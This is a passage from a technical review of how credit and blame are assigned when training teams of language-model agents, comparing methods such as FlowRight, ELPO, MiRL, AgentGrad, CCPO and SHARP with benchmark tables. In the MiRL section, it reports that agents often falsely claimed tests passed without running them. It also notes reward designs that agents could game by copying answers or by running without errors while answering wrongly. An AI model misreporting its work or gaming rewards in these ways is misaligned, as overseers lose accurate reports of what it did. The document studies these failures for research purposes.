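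| Test | GRPO (%) | GRPO with DM-PRM (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3 | 90.0 | 23.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | 92.9 | 29.2 |
| WebShop | 59.1 | 72.2 | 13.1 |

Both ALFWorld rows average three training runs per method, and the methods trained on the same games. The 95% interval for the gain in familiar rooms runs from 17.3 to 30.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. In WebShop, 91% of the standard test goals also occur in training, so part of the gain is on familiar goals. On goals absent from training, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method.

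The step scores help from the start, when the final score gives almost no information. In the first round of training, all eight runs failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. Jev still distinguished useful steps within the failed ALFWorld runs. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit. Scoring added less than 2% to the training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run, compared with an estimated $50 to $150 per run for MAPPA's coach.

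But most of the gain in familiar rooms doesn't require a judge. GiGPO, an existing method, finds moments when several runs of the same task reach exactly the same state and compares what happened after each action. It reached 86.3% using only final scores. Adding Jev's scores to GiGPO added another 4.9 points on ALFWorld and 3.5 on WebShop. In a team, each agent reads free text from the others, so runs will rarely reach exactly the same state. A judge may therefore help more there than these smaller gains suggest, but nobody has tested DM-PRM on a team.

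The quality of the scores matters a lot. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all others. After 60 rounds, the success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with Jev. The rule had taught the agent to look around and check its inventory. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are very large. Jev's question also helped it by spelling out what counts as progress in a household.

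### When accurate scores discourage the necessary action

On WebShop, this first form of credit would have made the agent worse. Before training, the agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev correctly gives its purchases low scores. Jev also correctly gives favorable scores to leaving a product page that doesn't match. The mean score over all steps in the first round was 0.20.

| Action | Mean score before training |
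|---|---|
| Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |

Buying falls below the mean, so it gets negative credit on average, while searching and going back get positive credit. An agent that follows these scores learns to browse, but it can only succeed by buying something. The credit for each step doesn't include the value of what that step makes possible later. In a pilot run, the number of episodes that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds.

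Fan and colleagues fixed this by replacing $\mu_x$ with the mean score of the same kind of action on the same kind of page, so the agent's purchases are compared only with other purchases. If most purchases for a task score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the good one now gets a large positive credit and the others a small negative one. Because the credits for each kind of action add up to zero, the agent can learn from the scores which product to buy, but it has to learn whether to buy from the final reward. A click that does nothing counts as an ordinary action of its page, since it would otherwise be compared only with other useless clicks.

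Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one depends on the action. It is meant to remove the judge's preference for browsing, but it also removes any correct preference between kinds of action. Fan and colleagues therefore kept the first form for ALFWorld, where the actions that complete a task, such as taking and heating objects, already scored above the mean. A developer can tell the two cases apart before the first update by comparing the average scores.

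MAPPA's scoring scale could cause the same problem. It allows 4 or 5 points for code that fails with an error, but caps the analyst at 3 if its predictions on a classification task are close to random. Read literally, the scale can give an analyst whose code crashes a higher score than one that submits near-random predictions, although only the second has given the team something to improve. Batch-wide normalisation doesn't correct this, because it subtracts the same number from both scores.

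## Does correcting or penalising only the located error improve the team?

A coach that scores every action of every agent needs a model call for each action. If a failure has one main cause, a developer could instead use the attribution to change only what went wrong. Researchers have tried penalising the role at fault, retrying the task from just before the error, and rewriting the blamed agent's prompt. They have also proposed training the agent on a corrected version of its faulty message.

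### A charge on the role at fault

FlowRight, Guo and colleagues' method, assembles a new team for every task. A model called the Generator writes a workflow that lists the agents, their instructions and the order in which they pass on results. An Inventor can add new tools or agents, and downstream agents carry out the work. Each role's penalty equals the share of its own components, or nodes, that are at fault.

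FlowRight finds these faults in the execution record, so it needs no judge model, labels or extra runs. If a node fails after a node it depends on has failed, FlowRight blames the earliest failure in the chain. It blames no node for a lost connection to the model provider, and it doesn't blame a node that fails inside a loop but succeeds on its last pass.

These rules only work for failures that leave a trace. In the run with the missing labels, saving two files instead of three raises no error, so the data engineer's node looks sound. If the modeller's code then crashes for lack of labels, the modeller's node is the earliest failure and the rules penalise the modeller. If the modeller only reports the problem, there may be no failed node, and Guo and colleagues leave such faults to the reward for the final answer. The −1/3 penalty calculated earlier for the data engineer therefore assumes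 better tracing than FlowRight has.

The penalty has a weight of 0.1, while a correct answer has a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the role, but the penalty can still dominate the update when every attempt fails. Suppose eight workflows all give wrong answers, and in four of them one of five nodes fails visibly. Each of those four workflows loses 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.01 here, so the advantages become −1 and +1, as large as they would be if half of the workflows had answered correctly.

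The team can therefore learn from tasks on which it always fails, but it learns to favour workflows that run without errors and give wrong answers. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues gave no separate reward for running to completion in their main experiments. When they added that reward with a weight of 0.1, it helped on coding tasks but lowered average accuracy across all tasks by 2.2 points with the smaller of their two models.

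Guo and colleagues tested FlowRight on twelve datasets of documents, slides, charts, code, mathematics and finance. They made the tasks harder by bundling several questions together or hiding the relevant input among others. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a single agent with tools scored 20.7% on average, and an untrained FlowRight team scored 32.1%. Training added the following gains.

| Roles trained | Gain over the untrained team (points) |
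|---|---|
| Downstream agent only | 0.88 |
| Inventor only | 0.90 |
| Generator only | 2.83 |
| One role that builds the workflow and one that runs it | 3.06 |
| Generator and Inventor | 4.06 |
| Several agents together | 5.03 |

Training several roles together clearly did better than training one, but these gains come from the whole reward, and blame is a small part of it. Guo and colleagues separated the parts by training the Generator with one reward term added at a time. Under GRPO, rewarding only a readable output and a correct answer gained 0.07 points. A reward for writing a valid workflow added 2.07 points, and the blame term added another 0.69. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all runs score the same, the blame term added 0.75.

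The test sets contain well over ten thousand questions, so the choice of questions probably can't explain a gain of 0.7 points. Variation between training runs might explain it, since the settings list only one random seed. But the two algorithms agree closely, which makes a small real effect more likely.

Even so, we can learn little from this test about dividing blame within a team. The Generator designs and connects the nodes, so its share of the blame covers essentially the whole workflow. If one node in five fails, the Generator is penalised for a partly broken workflow, but the penalty doesn't separate its mistakes from those of other agents. That separation matters only when several roles train together, and Guo and colleagues did not repeat their joint-training experiment without the blame term. Even in joint training, penalties can overlap, because a failed node can count against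 both the Generator that designed it and the downstream agent that ran it. A role can also dilute its penalty by adding harmless nodes.

### A corrected message at the first error

A preference pair consists of two messages that an agent could send in the same situation, one marked as better. Unlike a penalty, it shows the agent a better message as well as a worse one. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such pairs from a team's failures.

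In this procedure, a judge reads a failed run up to a given message and decides whether the team is still on track. The first error $t^*$ is the earliest message after which the judge decides it is not. That message becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, $y^-$. The preferred half, $y^+$, can be an edited version of that message, a message from a successful run in a similar situation, or a repair written by a person or another model.

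For the missing labels, the shared situation $h$ is the folder and the conversation just before step 3. The rejected message saves the features alone, and the preferred one saves the labels as well. A standard way to train on such a pair is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right).$$

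Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in probability. Only the data engineer's message enters the loss, so the pair does not update the modeller or the analyst if they have their own weights.

The loss depends on the relative probability of the two messages, so it can fall even when $y^+$ becomes less likely. Doubling the probability of $y^+$ and halving that of $y^-$ lowers the loss as much as halving the probability of $y^+$ and cutting that of $y^-$ to an eighth. In the second case, the data engineer becomes less likely to save the labels in the recommended way and more likely to do something that appears in neither message. This risk is higher when a stronger model wrote the repair in a form that the agent would rarely produce.

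Yang and colleagues also want to protect agents that try to rescue a run, so they add a second judge that labels each message after the first error. A message gets a 1 if it helps steer the team back towards success and a 0 if it goes along with the failure. Some single-agent methods instead mark everything after the first error as wrong, which would penalise the modeller for reporting the missing file. With the second judge, that report could earn a 1. The analyst's empty submission would probably get a 0, even though the analyst had no model to apply. The preference pair covers only the first error, so these labels would have to enter training separately, for example as rewards.

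Allowing for repairs complicates the search for the first error. To reduce the number of judge calls, Yang and colleagues use a binary search, which is reliable only if a team that goes off track stays off track. Suppose that in a run of eight messages, message 3 is wrong, message 4 repairs it and message 7 ruins the result. The search finds the team on track after message 4 and again after message 6, so it returns message 7. If the repair comes at message 5 instead, the search finds the team off track after message 4 and returns message 3. By the definition, the search should return message 3 in both cases, even though the team repaired that error and message 7 caused the failure.

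The framework treats successful runs separately, dividing the reward among agents according to their Shapley values. Yang and colleagues present both methods as theory and report no experiments.

Pairs of preferred and rejected actions are easier to build when an agent often returns to the same situation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this for a single agent that operates web pages, with a checker that passes or fails every action. It pairs two attempts that reached the same page with the same goal and then diverged. If the goal asks for high priority, selecting "High" is the preferred action and selecting "Low" is the rejected one. Two runs of a team rarely produce the same conversation, so the preferred action would more often have to be written as a correction.

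A written repair should be tested before it is used for training. If the located message was harmless, the original and the repair are equally good for the task and differ only in who wrote them. Training on many pairs like this would teach the agent to imitate the corrector's style.

### New attempts around the error

An agent can also look for the better action itself. ELPO, the method in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, trains a single agent that solves mathematics, science and programming problems by writing and running code. It searches a failed run for the step after which the agent could no longer succeed, then trains the agent on the new attempts made during that search.

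The search keeps the first half of the run and lets the agent finish from there one to three times. If any attempt succeeds, the fatal step must lie in the second half; otherwise, the search continues in the first half. A 40-step run therefore needs about six probes ($\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$).

Halving is valid only if a run's chance of success stays at zero once it reaches zero. Let $p_m$ be the chance of success when the agent continues from the end of step $m$. If $p_m$ is above zero, so is the chance at every earlier point, because the agent might repeat the recorded steps up to $m$ and succeed from there. So $p_m$ can't rise again from zero, and there is a single boundary to find. This holds even when agents repair mistakes, unlike with Yang and colleagues' test of whether a team is on track.

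But one to three attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from a small one. Suppose a mistake at step 15 of a 40-step run cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10%. The agent repairs it at step 25, bringing the chance back to 60%, and then makes a fatal error at step 32. The first probe starts after step 20, where three attempts all fail with probability $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$. If all three fail, the search discards the second half of the run and will most likely end at step 15. Training on that step would still be useful, since the mistake did real damage, but it would miss the fatal error. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* acknowledges that low success rates and unpredictable tools can mislead the search.

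ELPO fixes the total number of attempts at 16 per problem. It collects up to three failed runs and searches for the error in the one where the model's uncertainty rose most after receiving tool results. It then compares the attempts that branched from the same point. For example, if one of three succeeds, that branch gets a positive advantage and the other two get a negative one. Each step's final advantage gives equal weight to this comparison and the ordinary comparison of complete runs.

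ELPO also corrects the located error more strongly. Training of this kind usually stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen to 80% of its value before the update. ELPO lets the probability fall to 68.5% for every token from the fatal step to the end of the run. In a team, those tokens would include the modeller's honest report, so a developer would need to limit the stronger correction to the agent that made the mistake.

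With a 7-billion-parameter model, ELPO averaged 60.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 51.2% for GRPO and 59.4% for DemyAgent, the best of the other training methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ELPO scored 72.6% and DemyAgent scored 71.9%. Most of ELPO's gain over GRPO can therefore be achieved without locating errors.

Removing the search itself lowered accuracy by about two points, from 48.1% to 45.8% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 31.1% to 29.1% on the 2025 problems. Removing the detailed comparison of branches lowered the scores further, to 43.4% and 28.9%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences are suggestive at best.

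The runs were also much shorter than 40 steps. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* checked the located steps against a more thorough test of recoverability. The search picked the right step in 66.8% of failed runs, compared with 32.6% for a random choice. The random-choice rate implies about three candidate steps per run, for which two probes are usually enough. It is an open question whether the search would remain accurate in long team runs.

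*MiRL* also restarts the agent near its errors, but it targets mistakes that recur across tasks. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter agent that works by typing shell commands. They first ran the untrained agent in 2,017 environments while a larger model checked each step. When the larger model flagged a step, it also wrote a correction so that the run could continue and reveal later mistakes. The agent never trained on these corrections.

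This produced 12,746 wrong steps, and eight types of error accounted for 52.1% of them. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they pass without running them. For each of these eight types, Tian and colleagues sampled 80 situations from just before the error. They tried to restore each situation by rerunning all earlier commands in a fresh environment, and kept it only if every command gave exactly the same output as before. Only 219 of the 640 situations (34%) passed.

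Training then started groups of 16 attempts from these situations. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge confirmed that its first five steps avoided the error in question. The second condition matters because careless behaviour, such as submitting unchecked work, sometimes succeeds, and rewarding only the final result would then reinforce it.

Tian and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using 189 environments each time, and measured success on two benchmarks of command-line tasks.

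| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, from the start of the task | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Environments with the recurring errors, from the start | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| The same environments, from just before the error | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, with a reward only if the agent also avoids the error | 51.8 | 21.3 |

Starting runs near the error recovered the performance lost with the harder environments, but beat ordinary training on random environments by only 1.9 and 0.4 points. Most of the net gain came from not rewarding successful runs that repeated the error.

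The complete method also did better than TMax-4B, which was trained on the final result alone with a pool of 14,600 environments. TMax-4B scored 47.4% and 20.6%, and MiRL used 35% as many attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 further evaluations of each agent gave 21.1% and 20.2%, nearly a tie. Tian and colleagues trained each version once and used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose the checkpoint, so the scores on that benchmark are probably somewhat high.

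MiRL made the errors themselves rarer. In new situations where the untrained agent had made false claims about tests, it did so again in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 8.1% after MiRL. Training on the final result reduced the rate only slightly, to 22.5% for TMax-4B, even with far more environments. A second judge, which had played no part in the reward, found a similar fall for MiRL, from 29.8% to 11.7%.

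The stricter reward leaves more groups without a training signal. All 16 attempts earned zero in 42.2% of MiRL's groups, compared with 27.3% under ordinary training on random environments. Restoration would also be harder for a team, because the developer must rebuild every agent's context along with the shared files.

### Rewriting the blamed agent's prompt

A developer can correct one agent in a team by editing its prompt, without changing the model. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo et al., 2026) uses hints to decide which prompt to edit. After a failed run, the method adds a hint to the last agent's prompt and reruns the team from that agent onwards. If the team still fails, the method removes the hint and adds one to the previous agent's prompt, repeating this until a run succeeds. Starting at the end saves computation because the earlier agents' outputs can be reused.

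After a successful run, AgentGrad has two outputs from the same agent for the same input, one produced without the hint and one with it. A language model compares them and describes how the prompt should change to produce the better output without the hint. AgentGrad groups similar descriptions from different failures and turns each group into a general instruction. In one example, an agent had revealed an organisation's name in one failure and a location in another, and the resulting instruction was to replace identifying details with placeholders. AgentGrad keeps a prompt edit only if, without any hints, it improves results on the failures that prompted it and then on a separate validation set.

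The search finds an agent that can fix the failure, which may not be the agent that caused it. In the run with the missing labels, a hint might lead the modeller to rebuild them from the original table. The search would then stop and edit the modeller's prompt, and the data engineer would keep omitting the labels. Chu and colleagues say they look for a sufficient correction and do not try to assign responsibility. Such a correction may improve the team's results, but a developer should not assume that the agent it changes caused the failure.

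The hints are based on the correct answer or on requirements it must meet, so the last agent in the chain could succeed by copying the answer, whatever the earlier agents did wrong. Combining lessons from several failures and testing the new prompt without hints should filter out most edits that merely give away an answer.

Chu and colleagues tested AgentGrad on five benchmarks, including questions that require several documents and requests that an agent must pass on without revealing private information. With GPT-5-mini as the model behind every agent, AgentGrad raised average performance by 11.8 points, from 67.7% to 79.5%. GEPA, the best competing prompt-rewriting method, raised it by 9.2 points. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, AgentGrad gained 9.7 points and GEPA gained 7.6.

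Choosing the right agent explains only part of the improvement. On two of the benchmarks, adding the hint-based choice of agent to a plain version of the method raised scores by 1.4 and 3.8 points, each about one and a half times its standard error. Using the corrected output to write the edit and grouping related lessons added a further 4.6 and 5.6 points. Knowing what the agent should have done therefore seems to help more than knowing which agent to change.

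When hints could fix a failure, giving them to one agent was usually enough. Giving hints to one agent at a time fixed 186 of 244 failures, and giving them to all agents at once fixed 190, leaving 54 unfixed. This suggests that updating one agent per failure would rarely miss a repair that requires changing several agents. It doesn't show that most failures have one cause, because a well-informed agent can make up for another agent's mistake.

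Chu and colleagues use AgentGrad's two outputs only to edit prompts and don't train the models behind the agents. The outputs could also serve as a preference pair of the kind Yang and colleagues propose, because they share the same input and the preferred one has already led the team to success. A developer would still have to exclude copied answers and repeat each rerun to rule out luck.

None of these methods has yet been shown to train a team of separate models by acting only on the located error. FlowRight comes closest because it updates several roles in one team. However, those roles can share a model or have their own, and Guo and colleagues do not specify which setup produced the 5.03-point gain. ELPO and MiRL train single agents, while AgentGrad improves teams without changing their models' weights.

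## Does measuring each agent's contribution by removing it work better?

A developer can also assess an agent by running the team without it and comparing the scores, which doesn't require interpreting the log. If the team scores higher without its planner, the planner did harm. Researchers used this idea long before language models existed.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with $x$ guests is worth $x e^{-x/6}$ to the group, which is highest at six guests. Each agent's reward was the group's result minus the result without that agent, now called a difference reward:

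$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the group's total, $z$ lists everyone's choices, and $z_{-i}$ is the same list with agent $i$'s choice deleted.

A seventh guest lowers the value of a night from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for coming is −0.03. If the guests split the night's value equally, the same agent gets +0.31 and keeps coming. Under equal shares, the group's result got worse over time. When every agent received the group's total, they reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. The group total and the difference reward favour the same choices, because an agent can't influence the term subtracted from the total. The difference reward also removes most of the noise that the other 167 agents cause.

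Removing a guest is easy in the bar problem because it only changes the head count. Wolpert and colleagues call the comparison fictional because they don't work out how the other agents would have reacted. In a team of language models, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, so a developer who removes one agent has to rerun the agents that come after it.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out two other difficulties. Each agent needs its own extra simulation, and someone has to choose a default action to put in place of the real one. Their method, COMA, compares the action with the average of what the agent might have done:

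$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big).$$

$Q$ is a critic, a learned estimate of the final score given the situation $s$ and all agents' actions $\mathbf{u}$. The sum averages $Q$ over every action $u'$ open to agent $a$, weighting each action by its probability given the agent's history $\tau^a$ and holding the other agents' actions $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ fixed. Because the sum doesn't depend on the action the agent took, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

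Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each unit picks from a short list of actions. A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to sum over. Keeping the other agents' actions fixed also makes little sense if those actions are replies to the message.

### Dividing the result among all agents

Contributions measured by removing one agent at a time don't necessarily add up to the team's score. Suppose a solver answers 60% of questions alone but only 50% when it reads a thinker's notes, and the thinker alone answers none. The thinker's contribution is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the solver's is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. These add up to 0.4, although the team scores 0.5.

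The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide blame between steps, fixes this by averaging an agent's effect over every group of other agents it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S+i) - v(S)\big).$$

The full team has $n$ agents, and the sum covers every group $S$ of the others, including the empty one. $|S|$ is the group's size, $v(S)$ is its score, and $S+i$ is the same group with agent $i$ added. With two agents, both weights are ½:

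$$\phi_{\text{thinker}} = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(0.5-0.6) = -0.05, \qquad \phi_{\text{solver}} = \tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.5-0) = 0.55.$$

The thinker's credit is negative, and the two values add up to 0.5. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) states that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never changes anything gets nothing, and each agent's share for two combined tasks is the sum of its shares for each task.

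Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 4 subsets for two agents and 1,024 for ten. It takes less computation if the reward depends on separate claims and it is known which agent made each one. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), two members of a team report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. A shared reward gives all three the same amount, while the Shapley value splits the credit for the finding between the two who reported it and assigns the penalty for each wrong claim to the agent that made it.

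### Training a thinker on the difference

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply removal to a team of two. A thinker writes out its reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a solver reads the problem and the reasoning and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, generates four answers to each problem this way, and four more from the solver without the thinker. The thinker's credit is

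$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the thinker gets +1 when only the joint answer is right, −1 when only the solver's own answer is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong.

Li, Tian and colleagues prove that this subtraction doesn't bias the thinker's gradient under one condition. For a given problem and a given solver, $R_{\text{solo}}$ must not depend on what the thinker wrote in the joint run. CCPO meets the condition by drawing the solver's own answers separately. If $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the thinker's message, then $\mathbb{E}[g\,R_{\text{solo}}] = 0$ and

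$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,R_{\text{joint}}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient under the shared reward. So the difference gives the thinker the same expected gradient as the shared reward, and the subtraction can only change the noise. The theorem also gives a condition under which the noise falls, but only compared with a method that subtracts nothing. GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, and compared with that, subtracting a separate solver-only score from each run adds noise. If the team is right 60% of the time and the solver alone 50%, the variance of the score rises from 0.24 to 0.49.

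The theorem covers the raw difference, but CCPO transforms that difference before using it to train the thinker. It standardises the difference with running averages and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, then normalises the result within each problem's group of four. If the solver working alone always fails or always succeeds on a problem, the thinker's advantages are the same as under GRPO with the shared reward.

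The solver needs a different reward because the team can't answer without it. CCPO uses a weighted average of the standardised joint and solo scores, and gives the joint score more weight if the thinker has helped in the past. The weights change little. For example, if the thinker rescues 15% of answers and spoils 5%, the joint score gets a weight of 0.56. The two scores also come from separately written answers, so when the average is used to reward one answer, the other answer's score is noise.

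Large gains would therefore be surprising. The table gives accuracy in percent after GRPO training, first with the shared reward and then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | – | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | – | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
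| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0 → 79.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons. On MATH500, it gained 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 problems. The largest changes were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 57.5% to 45.0% is a difference of five problems. Over all the problems in the table, accuracy rose from about 49.1% to 50.2%.

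Li, Tian and colleagues trained each version once, and a second run could easily move the results by a point. CCPO also used more computation, generating 12 messages per problem compared with 8 for the shared reward, and the shared-reward teams received no extra runs to make up the difference.

The thinkers also contributed little even after training. Removing the thinker lowered MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.4 for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B team's CCPO-trained solver scored 76.0% alone, slightly more than the complete team trained on the shared reward. Some of CCPO's gain may therefore come from a better solver rather than better credit for the thinker.

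### Agents that score one another

The same study includes SEPO, which assigns credit by judgement instead of removal. A program first checks the final answer and gives it $R = +1$ or $-1$. Each agent then scores itself and its partner on a fixed scale. SEPO averages the two scores an agent receives and divides by the team's total to get that agent's weight $w_i$. The agent's reward is

$$r_i = R + 0.2\,R\,(w_i - \bar w_i),$$

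where $\bar w_i$ is the agent's average weight over the attempts at the same problem. Since the weights lie between 0 and 1, the scores can never move the reward by more than 0.2.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the thinker has a weight of 0.7 instead of its usual 0.5. Its reward is −1.04, and the solver's is −0.96. A high weight brings an agent more credit after a success and more blame after a failure, so the scores have to measure how much each agent influenced the answer. If the agents score the quality of the work instead, SEPO penalises the better worker more in every failed run. The agents' own rewards also depend on the scores they give.

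The judgements matter most when every attempt at a problem fails. The checked rewards are then all −1, so normalisation can turn small differences in the scores into full-sized advantages, as with FlowRight's penalty.

Li, Tian and colleagues compared the three rewards using GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The differences on individual benchmarks again went in both directions. On AMC23, for example, SEPO scored 7.5 points below the shared reward with the smallest model and 10 points above it with a team of two different models. The next table converts their percentages into problems solved, out of about 1,227 across the five benchmarks.

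| Team | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B in both roles | 530 | 538 | 537 |
| Olmo 3 7B in both roles | 835 | 829 | 832 |
| One of each | 817 | 823 | 815 |
| Total | 2,182 | 2,190 | 2,184 |

The three rewards are practically tied. Li, Tian and colleagues write that both their methods outperform the shared reward here, but a difference of two or eight problems in almost 3,700 is too small to support that. The mixed team solved 663 problems before training, so training helped a great deal with all three rewards. SEPO's result is weak evidence against blame by judgement in general, because its scores had little influence on the reward and came from the agents being trained.

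### Removing workers from a larger team

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that splits a question into subtasks for workers, which search the web or run code. One 8-billion-parameter model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward has three parts:

$$r_m = 0.9\,R + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m.$$

$R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, $C_m$ is the agent's own credit, and $T_m$ is the share of its tool calls that were valid. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the formula for the Shapley value, but SHARP uses a simpler method that hides one worker's output, lets the team answer again, and subtracts the new score from the old one. If two workers find the same fact, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero credit, whereas the Shapley value would split the credit equally between them. The planner's credit is proportional to the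 average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part of the reward never penalizes the planner for a harmful subtask.

When SHARP hides one worker, it keeps what the others did, even though the planner may have assigned a later subtask because of what the hidden worker reported. Suppose the first worker identifies a film's director and the second then looks up the director's birthplace. With the first report hidden, the second still contains the birthplace, so the answer stays right and the first worker gets no credit. The score without the first worker therefore depends on what that worker wrote, which violates the condition in CCPO's theorem.

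On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, the team scored 47.0% without this credit, 47.6% when only the planner received it, 48.0% when only the workers did, and 50.8% when both did. The test set has 200 questions, so the full gain amounts to seven or eight questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.6%, while MATPO, the best team trained without such credit, scored 30.8%. The 14% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over the average of several teams, one of which was untrained.

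Crediting every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

More than four in five of the workers' subtasks received zero credit because removing the worker did not change whether the answer was right. After training with SHARP, 13.0% of subtasks turned a wrong answer into a right one, up from 11.0% before training, and 4.4% did the reverse, down from 5.5%.

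Removal measures an agent's effect on the score, so an agent can receive negative credit for a correct report. In one of the harmful cases, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. With the report hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", which was evidently the expected answer. The worker therefore received negative credit for a report that someone reading the log would probably have approved of.

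### When the team can't do without anyone

Removing an agent can show that it makes the team worse even though its messages look sensible, which is hard to see in a log. Removal is much less useful when every agent is necessary. Suppose no agent in the data-science team can do another's job. Removing any agent from a successful run lowers the score from 1 to 0, so all three get +1. Removing any agent from a failed run leaves the score at 0, so all three get 0. The shared reward gives the same values. In the run with the missing labels, the data engineer and the modeller therefore receive the same credit, while an attributor could have identified step 3. With removal, an agent can be blamed for a failure only if the others would have succeeded without it, and even then the blame applies to everything the agent did, including the careful cleaning.

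A team with a member missing may also behave in ways it never would in use. A solver that has learned to rely on the thinker's notes may do badly without them, and the thinker's credit then rises although its notes are no better. In *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), this effect appears as an offset. The average credit of a message under removal is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{message}] = A(\text{message}) + \big(V_{\text{with agent}} - V_{\text{without agent}}\big).$$

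The first term is the advantage. The second is the value of having the agent at all. Because the second term is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, it doesn't change which message the agent should prefer, but it distorts comparisons between agents. An agent that writes a typical message can look better than another agent because any message in its position helps.

Chen, Sun and colleagues measured the offset for the first agent in a team of three on 150 mathematics problems. On 52 of these, the later agents' answers depended strongly on the first agent's message, and the sampled messages led to different success rates. On those 52 problems, the offset averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the values ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. Part of that spread is sampling noise, because the average with the agent present came from 16 runs per problem. Deleting the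 message gave results indistinguishable from replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

### Replacing a message instead of removing its author

C3, the method that Chen, Sun and colleagues propose, avoids the offset by crediting single messages. It samples several alternatives to a message from the same agent and replays the rest of the run from each one. If every alternative gets the same number of continuations, its advantage is

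$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\hat Q_k,$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the average final score after alternative $j$ and $n$ is the number of alternatives. The estimate is unbiased if the program records and restores everything that affects the later agents.

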